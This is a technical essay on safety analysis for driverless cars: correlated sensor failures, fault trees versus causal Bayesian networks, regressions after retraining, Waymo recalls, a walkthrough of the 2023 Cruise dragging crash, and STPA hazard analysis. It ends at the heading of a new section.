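Robotic systems that reason about uncertain scenes often treat facts about the scene as independent. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) uses a model that interprets images to estimate the probability of individual facts, such as whether a shelf is clear. The method multiplies these probabilities to rank possible states of the scene, then gives the robot's planner the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Azran and Keren acknowledge that the facts are probably not independent.

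Suppose a robot's model assigns a 90% probability to each of two shelves being clear, but a reflection would make it wrong about both shelves or about neither. The true probabilities are then 90% that both are clear and 10% that both are occupied. If the robot assumes independence, it instead assigns 81% to both being clear, 9% to each case where only one is clear, and 1% to both being occupied.

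With a threshold of 85%, the false assumption of independence gives the planner one state it doesn't need. This makes the planner more cautious than necessary, but the set still contains the true state 90% of the time. With a threshold of 98%, the planner receives every state except the one in which both shelves are occupied, which is the state in which the robot is wrong about both. The set therefore contains the true state only 90% of the time instead of 98%. In this example, the false assumption leaves out the joint error at the high thresholds that safety requires.

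### A fleet as many copies of one component

Every car in a robotaxi fleet normally runs the same software, so when one car mishandles a situation, the others tend to mishandle it too. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software, which it said had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

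Both cars had the same weakness, and the same pickup exposed each of them to the condition that triggered it. The second collision was therefore not a coincidence in the way that two burst tyres would be, and the beta factor (β) was close to 1.

Running identical software across a fleet doesn't change the average number of crashes, but it can make them come in clusters. As Weast points out, a million cars that each crash once in a million hours will together average one crash an hour, whether or not their failures are related. A fleet that averages ten crashes a year might have ten unrelated ones every year, or 100 within a few days once a decade, when an unfamiliar road layout appears in many places at once. A fault tree for a single car gives the same probability in both cases, so an analyst who cares about the difference needs a separate top event for the fleet.

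Waymo's later recalls also involved weaknesses shared by the whole fleet. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars for this in June 2026, and the US road safety regulator NHTSA said they all had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

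Waymo issued another recall in November over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes, and also recalled them because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the company's entire driverless fleet. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. The state said three of them had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem with closed lanes.

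When cars share software, one update can repair all of them, whereas retraining thousands of human drivers would take years. But if the update doesn't work, every car still has the fault. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and said that all of them had been running the corrected software since 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

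## Shared conditions on the road and causal Bayesian networks

Two sensors with separate software, clocks and calibration still operate in the same traffic. On a crowded road, a car is more likely to hide part of a pedestrian, which makes the camera's neural network more likely to miss them. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) tested a YOLO detector on KITTI, a set of recordings from German roads. The detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians but only 3% of fully visible ones. According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), detectors perform worst when the pedestrian's lower body is hidden, typically by a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle.

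Dense traffic can also degrade a radar. A nearby vehicle's strong echo can mask a pedestrian's, as *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) observed on real streets, and other cars' radars interfere. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026) simulated this interference on a motorway. Without countermeasures, a radar detected its target more than 95% of the time in light traffic, but less than 20% of the time in the worst cases with more vehicles and more radars. Interference was worse with 143 vehicles than with 334, because tightly packed vehicles block each other's signals. A yes-or-no "dense traffic" event can't represent interference that is worst at intermediate density.

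An analyst might put "heavy occlusion" under the camera's misses and "dense traffic" under the radar's, then multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The stuck gauge at the gasoline tank could go under both gates because it always disabled the alarm. Dense traffic only makes a hidden pedestrian more likely, and a standard fault tree has no gate for an event that raises another's probability without always causing it.

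### Observing a condition and changing it

A Bayesian network can represent such partial influences. It is a graph with a node for each variable, such as weather or traffic density, and arrows that never form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The probability of a complete combination of states is the product of one entry from each table:

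P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The fragment that Qi and colleagues sketched for HILLS was a network of this kind. A network is causal if every arrow also runs from a cause to its effect. The direction often makes no difference to predictions from observed data, since poor light and a missed pedestrian are each evidence of the other. It matters when someone intervenes, because adding light may help the detector, but correcting the detector's output doesn't change the light.

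*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with constructed data, not real detector measurements. In its example, weather affects an object's luminance, and both weather and luminance affect the detector. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's probabilities.

| Luminance | Missed in sun | Missed in rain | Missed in snow | Missed when this luminance is observed | Missed when someone sets this luminance |
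|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High luminance has the lowest miss rate among observed images but the highest if someone sets it. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the weather:

- Observing: P(miss | high) = Σ P(weather | high) × P(miss | high, weather)
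- Intervening: P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | high, weather)

The sun shines in 60% of all cases but in 82.5% of those with high luminance. Results on bright images are therefore good because of the weather in those cases. An intervention on luminance, written "do", removes the arrow from weather to luminance, so the sun still shines in 60% of cases.

Distortion by a common cause is called confounding, and weather is the confounder here. Confounding can also affect real measurements. The hidden pedestrians in KITTI were 16.9 metres away on average and the visible ones 13.2 metres, so distance may explain some of the difference between 27% and 3%.

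In the constructed example, the detector misses 5.5% of objects overall. An engineer who trusted the correlation would add a processing step that brightens images, which would raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Using the causal effect, the engineer would instead aim for medium brightness. Darkening 40% of the bright images and brightening 10% of the dim ones would lower the miss rate to 5.39%.

That is an improvement of only 2%, and it depends on Gansch and colleagues' further assumption that an image brightened by software is equivalent to one taken in better light. Software can't restore detail that a dark image never contained, so a real processing step would need its own test.

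### A fault tree and a network for the same two sensors

The second example from Gansch and colleagues, also with constructed data, has two redundant sensors. Object size and occlusion affect sensor 1, while traffic density and object distance affect sensor 2. The system almost never misses an object unless both sensors miss it. In the fault tree, all four conditions are independent basic events. The causal Bayesian network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion. For example, a small object has a 27% probability of heavy occlusion in dense traffic and a 5% probability in light traffic.

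To compare the two models, they use importance measures, which rank conditions by their influence on the top event. Birnbaum importance is the probability of failure when the condition is present minus the probability when it is absent. Risk reduction worth takes account of how common the condition is:

risk reduction worth = P(failure) / P(failure | condition absent)

A value of 2 means that the system would fail half as often without the condition.

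| Condition | Birnbaum importance, tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum importance, network (× 10⁻⁴) | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Heavy occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | Infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | Infinite | 2.31 |

The infinite values arise because sensor 2 in the tree fails only if traffic is dense and the object is distant. Without dense traffic, sensor 2 never fails, so the AND gate above the two sensors is never triggered and the formula divides by zero. Removing dense traffic would therefore eliminate the failure in the tree, but in the network it would make the failure 3.59 times rarer, because both sensors can still miss an object in lighter traffic.

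Most of this correction comes from sensor 2's own miss rates rather than from the link between the sensors. In the network's tables, sensor 2 misses about 2.5% of objects in dense traffic and 0.4% otherwise. Removing dense traffic would therefore cut its misses by a factor of 3.3, and the system's misses by about the same factor, even if the sensors were independent. A fault tree with one more basic event, "sensor 2 misses the object for another reason", would have given nearly the same answer as the network.

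The link in this example raises the number of joint misses by only about 6%, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.0008. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.40, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't show how much shared conditions matter on real roads.

A network also lets the analyst separate the routes by which a condition causes failures. Gansch and colleagues calculate what would happen if dense traffic affected only sensor 2, or if it acted only through occlusion and sensor 1. The route through sensor 2 alone accounts for 82% of the increase in failures from light to dense traffic, and the route through occlusion accounts for 2%. The remaining 15% or so appears only when both routes act together. A developer who can't remove the traffic would do best to make sensor 2 less sensitive to it.

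Importance measures need careful interpretation when conditions are linked. Heavy occlusion has the highest Birnbaum importance in the network, at 4.39 × 10⁻⁴, but that figure is based on association, and hidden objects are also more often small and in dense traffic. Setting heavy occlusion by intervention would raise the probability of failure by only about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than any of the other three conditions would. Gansch and colleagues therefore propose interventional versions of the measures. Comparing observed cases suggests that eliminating occlusion would make failures 2.49 times rarer, but the causal figure is 1.97. In a fault tree with independent basic events, the two figures would be the same.

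Intervening on two conditions at once resembles the search for minimal cut sets. Dense traffic with heavy occlusion makes failure 32 times as likely as it is in light traffic with no occlusion. Gansch and colleagues conclude that pairs of conditions acting on the same sensor rank relatively low because the other sensor still has to fail. An exception in their figures is dense traffic with a distant object, which acts mainly on sensor 2 but ranks third, making failure 23 times as likely.

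### Whether the causes must be known

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that safety assurance needs causal links between driving conditions and a network's errors. They consider error rates within classes of conditions sufficient. A detector may miss an object because of the object's surroundings, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. Proving that one condition caused the miss might require a second image that differs only in that condition, which may be impossible to make. Gansch and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an association between conditions and errors is not enough for making a safety argument or choosing safety measures.

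The brightness example supports Czarnecki and Kuwajima on estimating risk. If the car and its surroundings stay as they are, the detector misses 5.5% of objects however the analyst divides the images, and the analyst can calculate that rate without causal arrows.

The choice of classes matters when the surroundings change. Suppose the car moves to a region with 30% sun, 30% rain and 40% snow. An analyst who had measured miss rates only by luminance would predict that the car misses 6.1% of objects there. The correct figure is 7.5%, because more of the images at any given luminance now show snow. Miss rates measured by weather would have given the right prediction, provided each kind of weather brings the same light as before.

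Gansch and colleagues have the stronger case on safety measures, since the correlation in their example leads to a change that makes the detector worse. Finer classes would also have prevented the mistake. Medium luminance has the lowest miss rate in sun, rain and snow, so an analyst who compared images within each kind of weather would have chosen it without any special notation. The analyst would still need a causal reason to include weather.

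Controlling for every available variable isn't a safe substitute, because it can hide part of the effect under study. Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, analysed real dashcam recordings and estimated that rain slightly reduces traffic density at urban intersections during peak hours. Their program held the total number of objects constant in this comparison. That total presumably includes the vehicles that make up the traffic, and if so, holding it constant hides part of rain's effect on density. Similarly, an analyst who wants the full effect of dense traffic on missed pedestrians should not compare only pedestrians with equal occlusion, because traffic causes misses partly through occlusion.

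Czarnecki and Kuwajima partly agree with Gansch and colleagues. They accept that causal knowledge helps developers correct a weakness and strengthens a safety case, and they suggest using known triggering conditions to choose the classes. They also say that statistical influences may be easier to establish than the cause of a single miss. For example, developers can add artificial weather to a dataset and measure how the error rate changes, which is an intervention in Gansch and colleagues' sense.

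### Building a network from real driving

Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts decide where the arrows in the graph go and to fill in the probability tables from data, because people are prone to bias when they estimate probabilities. Programs can also learn a graph from data, but the result depends on what the data contain. Li and Ortiz had no information on road surface, drivers' intentions or the severity of the weather, and they treat the effects they estimated as hypotheses.

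BMW combined several sources for its first Level 3 system, which drives without supervision in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how engineers first use fault trees for early indications of risk, then move to Bayesian networks, which can include continuous quantities and shared causes. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together.

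The network's structure reduces the need for one enormous dataset because each probability table can be estimated from its own source. Customers' cars supply data on how often traffic situations occur, but they carry older sensors, so BMW needs a development fleet to measure how the new sensors perform. BMW also re-enacts rare situations on a test track. A track experiment is a literal intervention because engineers set the cars' speed and position, which breaks the usual link between those factors and everything else on the road.

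The experiments have to vary factors together. In the framework's illustrative example, which uses invented data, a team investigates what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a car intruding into the lane. The team finds no significant effect of the intruder's angle in 100 runs that change one factor at a time, but does find one in 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of four factors. The first series missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect.

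Filling in the conditional probability tables takes a lot of data, even with good experiments. The table for a detector node with four parents, each with three states, has 81 rows. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 in every row would take about 3,000 independent encounters per row without a miss, or 243,000 in all, and the rarest combinations would take the longest to collect.

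Dividing data into classes also leaves some classes with too little data. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a YOLO detector on BDD100K, a large set of real dashcam images. The detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daytime conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 43%, even if all 22 cases were independent. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate of uncertainty for each class so that the overall average doesn't hide such gaps. They also consider a Bayesian network for the whole system particularly difficult to build and maintain. Retraining a detector can make the network's tables, and perhaps its arrows, out of date.

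Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined whether a lidar detector that keeps false detections within a limit in one condition also does so in another. When they treated frames as independent, some limits no longer held after a change from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. When they counted each continuous recording once to account for the dependence between frames, neither KITTI nor nuScenes contained enough recordings to show that any limit was met.

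If the experts forget an arrow, more data will not reveal it unless someone checks for it. In Gansch and colleagues' network, distance affects only sensor 2, but Cao and colleagues found that both camera and lidar miss more objects at long range. Suppose sensor 1 misses 4% of distant objects and 0.43% of close ones, which leaves its overall miss rate at 1.5%. Both sensors would then miss the same object at least 3.5 times in 10,000, compared with 1.9 times in the published network. The forgotten arrow would thus increase joint misses by more than 80% without changing either sensor's overall miss rate. The arrow from traffic to occlusion increases joint misses by 6%.

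If traffic density is the only thing that connects the two sensors, their misses should be independent among encounters with equally dense traffic. An analyst could expose the error by testing this prediction on recordings from both sensors, but joint misses are rare. In 50,000 encounters, the published network predicts about 10, and the version with the additional arrow predicts about 18.

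## When the causal structure does not stay fixed

Even a correct causal graph describes only one software release on the roads as they were at one time. Developers retrain the networks, road crews close lanes, and the car changes what its cameras see by moving. Some developers also replace the detector, tracker and planner with one large network, which leaves the analyst no separate parts to connect in the graph.

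### New errors after retraining

A retrained network can be better on average and still fail on an input that the old one handled correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call this a negative flip. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If each copy was right in half of these cases, replacing one with the other would create new errors on 5.2% of images and correct as many. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 created new errors on about 3% of images.

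The joint-failure formula for redundant detectors also covers successive versions of one detector. If both versions fail with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(new version fails where the old one worked) = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

For the two classifiers, p is 0.217 and the formula gives a ρ of about 0.69, within the range that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for pairs of image networks. Such a high correlation is harmful in a redundant pair, but it is useful between versions because a new version that fails on the same inputs as the old one introduces fewer new failures. Even so, if a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 both before and after retraining, and ρ is 0.7, the old version would have detected 30% of the people the new one misses.

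Such a change can raise the risk even though the miss rate in the fault tree stays the same. Suppose engineers have added a rule to the tracker that catches nine in ten of the old detector's misses, so that only one pedestrian in 10,000 goes unnoticed. If 30% of the new detector's misses are of new kinds and the rule catches none of them, the car fails to notice those pedestrians as well as 10% of the other 70%. That is 3.7 pedestrians in 10,000, almost four times as many.

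In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for such regressions in planners, the networks that choose a car's path. They retrained two research planners on successive groups of real driving recordings and tested them in a simulator. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made some progress. One planner, PlanTF, passed 32 of 56 scenarios before retraining. Over 12 series of updates, scenarios went from pass to fail 146 times and from fail to pass 56 times, so PlanTF lost 38% of its original passes. In the main series, a single update typically reversed the result in 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group the planner had just learned, although the overall pass rate fell by no more than six percentage points.

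Some of that turnover is noise, since two series that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. PlanTF is also not a commercial product, and a company would presumably reject an update this bad. Still, the results show that a nearly constant pass rate can hide this many reversals.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, this cut the flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4% and hardly changed the error rate. For a similar purpose, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) adjusted the training objective at Fujitsu to protect one chosen class of car images (*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*). Developers can also mix stored examples from earlier training into each update. The simulator's driving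 score for one version of the second planner in *ContinualDrive* finished at 0.828 with stored examples, but fell from 0.823 to 0.318 without them, mostly because of the last group it learned.

Predicting where the flips will occur is harder. They are most likely when developers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), and can affect inputs the network classifies with high confidence. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the best warning signal depended on the task and the update.

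A software release can introduce a fault that goes unnoticed for weeks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* dates Waymo's school-bus fault to the software release of 20 August 2025. The first known event came on 22 September, when a robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The cause may have been ordinary code rather than a retrained network, but a fault tree drawn for the July software would have been out of date in either case.

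### Changed roads, weather and users

A component's failure probability can also change while the component stays the same, as in the earlier example of clear and murky water. An analyst who has a failure rate for each condition can correct the total by reweighting the conditions.

That correction fails when nobody has measured a rate for the new condition. Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar type of lane closure once in 10,000 kilometres and mishandles one in ten. The closures then add 10⁻⁵ hazards per kilometre, nine times as many as clear weather and fog together in the earlier example of a car approaching stopped vehicles. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway zones, which ABC7 Los Angeles reported in San Francisco and Phoenix, was this kind of problem.

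People also change their behavior. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, some may step out when the vehicle is closer. The detector would work as well as before, but it would have fewer frames in which to detect each pedestrian.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured an extreme case. They trained a network on real recordings to map the car's surroundings from camera and lidar data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the same network's maps scored 0.501 on real roads and 0.178 in a simulator. Moving from real roads to a simulator is a bigger change than moving from one city to another, so this drop doesn't indicate how the network would perform in a new city.

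### Errors that feed back through the car's motion

A driving network's output changes its next input. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from an unusual position. The training data may contain few such views because good drivers rarely drift out of position, so another error becomes more likely.

Written as rules in the style of a component table, the mechanism is

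off-centre = steering error

steering error = fresh error + off-centre · unfamiliar view

Substituting the first rule into the second puts "steering error" on both sides, and an ordinary fault tree can't represent that circular dependency. An analyst could delete the second term, since the loop can't start without a new error. The list of original causes would still be right, but the calculated probability could be far too low.

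The usual reply is to unroll the loop over time, giving each moment its own events:

error₁ = fresh₁

error₂ = fresh₂ + error₁ · unfamiliar₂

error₃ = fresh₃ + error₂ · unfamiliar₃

Causes now run only forward in time, so this is a proper tree. Suppose a fresh error occurs in one second out of 1,000, and the car leaves its lane after three consecutive seconds of errors. If the errors were independent, the probability of errors in all three of a given set of seconds would be 10⁻⁹. If one error causes another in the next second 20% of the time, and two in a row cause a third 50% of the time, the probability is about 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times as high.

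Unrolled trees grow quickly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's condition of at least 19 missed frames in 150 produces about 5 × 10²³ minimal cut sets, one for every choice of 19 frames. A gate that counts failures avoids listing these sets, as do the error patterns Czarnecki and Kuwajima use. Finding the 20% and the 50% is harder, because recordings of well-driven cars contain few images taken from the wrong position.

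For the same reason, testing a planner on recordings can give misleading results. In an open-loop test, the planner's proposed path is compared with the one the human driver took, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the planner directs. Li, Mao and colleagues tested the same planners both ways. After retraining, PlanTF's open-loop error was lower in 6 of the 12 series, but its closed-loop scores were worse in all 12. A rule that released updates when open-loop error fell would have approved half of these updates.

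Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Open-loop error measures distance from one human's path, but a planner can leave that path safely, or clip another car while following it closely. The worst failures also showed up in both tests, so open-loop testing is still an easy way to detect a planner that fails badly.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published a root cause analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The main events, with times measured from the robotaxi's impact, were:

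| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
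| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The robotaxi estimated the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. Because the pedestrian was lying so low and close to the car, the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The robotaxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to treat its position as unacceptable.

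As a minimal cut set, the dragging is

person under the car · impact judged to be at the side · lane edge mislabelled

Multiplying the three events' separate probabilities would underestimate their joint probability, because the first two events share a cause. The pedestrian's position, low in front of the bumper, put her where the car could run over her and also hid her from the lidar. The misjudgement was therefore most likely when moving the car would do the most harm.

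Pulling over is also supposed to be a safeguard, since a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. A fault tree normally lists the ways a safeguard can fail, but here the harm came from a safeguard that worked. The analyst has to put the manoeuvre on both sides of the account:

further harm = stay · hit from behind + pull over · person under the car

Suppose that a car that stays where it is after a collision is hit by another vehicle one time in 1,000, and that a person lies underneath the car after one collision in 100. If each case injures one person, a car that always pulls over would cause ten times as many further injuries as one that always stays. But pulling over would be better after a scrape with another car, when nobody is underneath. The right action depends on what the car has just hit, which the software had got wrong.

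A safeguard against a different problem limited the injury. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion of a rear wheel, and the software stopped the car because it treated the mismatch between the wheels as a sign that the car was no longer moving properly. Without that stop, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman, a safety engineer, argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator's approval before it moved again, but it waited only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

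Exponent and Koopman judge the first impact differently, although both rely on a calculation that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had ordered full braking by the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that stopping in time was physically possible and that the software had earlier warnings. Almost five seconds before the impact, it had predicted that the Nissan and the pedestrian were on paths that could collide. The planner did not use this prediction because it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. Koopman has the better argument about what to improve, since a car that had slowed at that point would not have needed to react exceptionally fast.

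Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November and said a vehicle running the updated version would have stayed still after this collision, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise has since ceased operations, so none of its driving systems remain on public roads.

### Networks with no detector or tracker

Exponent could identify which step went wrong because Cruise's system had a tracker, a collision detector, a map and a planner. An end-to-end driving system learns the whole path from sensor data to driving as one task. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into control commands, from modular ones, which keep parts for perception, prediction and planning but train them together.

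A monolithic network has no point between the sensors and the controls where an analyst could record a fault such as "missed pedestrian". A modular network has such points, but people often can't interpret the numbers that pass between its parts. Li, Xiao and colleagues showed that the connection between parts can also be fragile. They replaced a simulated car's perception network with another that differed only in its random starting values. The two networks mapped the car's surroundings about equally well on their own, scoring 0.593 and 0.586, but the car's driving score fell from 98.58 out of 100 to 34.91 after the swap.

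A fault tree with the basic event "perception network errs" would have given almost the same result before and after the swap. Neither network had become worse, but the planner could no longer use the numbers it received. A small translation layer between the two restored the score to 98.51, and retraining the planner restored it to 99.12. A developer who retrains or tests the whole system after every change would therefore catch the problem. The experiment covered one manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic.

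For a monolithic network, the analyst can still split the causal chain at the network's output and define hazardous patterns for the path or the commands, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do for missed detections. The tree then has one basic event instead of many, and the evidence must come from testing the complete system, which takes millions of encounters if the permitted failure rate is very low. If a separate program checks the path against data from its own sensor, the analyst could add an AND gate above this event. But if the checker relied on the driving network's perception, it would miss the same pedestrians as the network.

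### Fault trees in which order matters

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events. Moving the car is deadly after a person has fallen underneath but may be harmless before. Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. One kind produces an output only if its inputs occur in a given order. If two independent failures each have a small, constant rate, they occur in that order half the time, so an ordinary AND gate would give twice the correct probability. Another kind gives a unit one failure rate on standby and a different one when running, which handles the standby problem that Vesely and colleagues described.

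In *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (2018), Kölbl and Leue generated fault trees by computer. The engineer describes how each unit works and fails, and which computer runs each function. A program then searches the system's possible states for the shortest ordered sequences of events that lead to a hazard, and draws them as a fault tree with probabilities. If the engineer moves a function to another computer, the program can repeat the analysis with little extra work.

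This solves the problem of order but does not address learned components, which Kölbl and Leue leave out. Including a network would require a model of when it errs, and the program could only combine the figures someone puts into that model. The method also depends on the hazards the engineer chooses. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over would have broken none of Kölbl and Leue's three requirements: that the car keep driving information available, that it switch to its emergency mode after a failure, and that this mode last long enough for the car to reach safety.

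### Looking for unsafe commands instead of failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of failures. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas wrote its standard handbook. The method treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback, so feedback loops are a normal part of the analysis.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the controllers with their commands and feedback, identifies how each command could be unsafe, and then works out what could bring that about. The third step uses four fixed questions, which for Cruise's pull-over might produce these answers:

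| Way in which a command can be unsafe | Pulling over after a collision |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The car stays in a traffic lane and another vehicle hits it |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The car moves with a person underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves before anyone has checked what it hit |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car stops halfway between two lanes |

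For the second row, the last step would be to look for reasons the controller might lack accurate information about the person. For instance, the lidar might be unable to detect anything close to the bumper, or the software might be relying on an old position. No component has to break in any of these scenarios.

Although such a table is easy to fill in after the crash, STPA would have given Cruise's engineers a better chance than a fault tree of finding the problem beforehand. STPA requires engineers to ask when each command would do harm, while a fault tree that lists pulling over as a safeguard leads them to ask only how pulling over could fail.

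STPA doesn't produce probabilities. It lists a command as unsafe if the command leads to a hazard under worst-case conditions, however rare those are. The first two rows of the table describe opposing risks, and STPA can't determine which is greater. It also can't show whether a design meets a limit such as one collision in ten million hours. Some researchers use another method alongside STPA to estimate probabilities. Kou and colleagues cite a study that combines a version of STPA with a Bayesian network to estimate risks for connected vehicles.

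Kou and colleagues extend STPA to end-to-end driving, using a motorway assistant as their case study. They draw control loops for five stages, from designing the training scenes to deployment, and for the modules inside the network. Like HILLS, this brings mistakes in the training data into the analysis. Their loops connect perception, navigation and planning modules, so the approach offers little for a monolithic network, although they say it opens up the "black box". They also consider STPA resource-intensive. A pilot at Google that Mylius cites suggests the effort can be reasonable: two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company and found that it can reveal causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss.

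### Updating the numbers and repeating the analysis

An analyst can also keep the fault tree and update its probabilities with data from cars in service. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the old data. Suppose a detector failed in 2 of 20,000 encounters before a city rebuilt its roads and in 6 of 10,000 afterwards. Pooling the data gives 2.7 failures in 10,000, less than half the current rate of 6. Using only the recent data gives the right rate here, but would often cause false alarms when there are few encounters. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points to sequential tests that can monitor the risk of a model in service.

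Data from cars in service also include only the failures that a person or system detects. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back, no collision occurs and the car's record may contain no sign of the miss. Updating therefore works best for events that leave a trace, such as hard braking, or for errors that a second sensor can expose.

A program can redraw the fault tree at each release. Repeating the measurements takes much more work, but some of the old evidence can carry over. The new version's failure probability cannot exceed the old version's plus the rate of negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. To look for flips in a detector, developers can run both versions on the same recordings and have people check only the cases where the outputs differ.

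However, the overall rate of differences is a poor basis for approval because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. *Where Did the Update Go?* also found that an update can look confined on average while changing every decision in one group of inputs. Developers therefore need to declare where they expect changes and check each of the other groups separately.

The test software needs the same scrutiny. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), correcting a fault in the software that tested a network raised measured accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%. The faulty and corrected versions would both have passed an accuracy threshold, but comparing individual results exposed the change.

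Recordings are not enough to test a new version of a planner, because the old and new versions would steer the car to different places. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend closed-loop tests against the version in service, and keeping a group of scenes out of every update. They held out high-speed driving. Stored examples protected the second planner on the scenes it had trained on, but helped much less on the high-speed scenes, where its average path error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that increase was present after the first update, and part of it may come from a change in how they averaged the network's weights.

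## What safety standards require for shared failures and learned components

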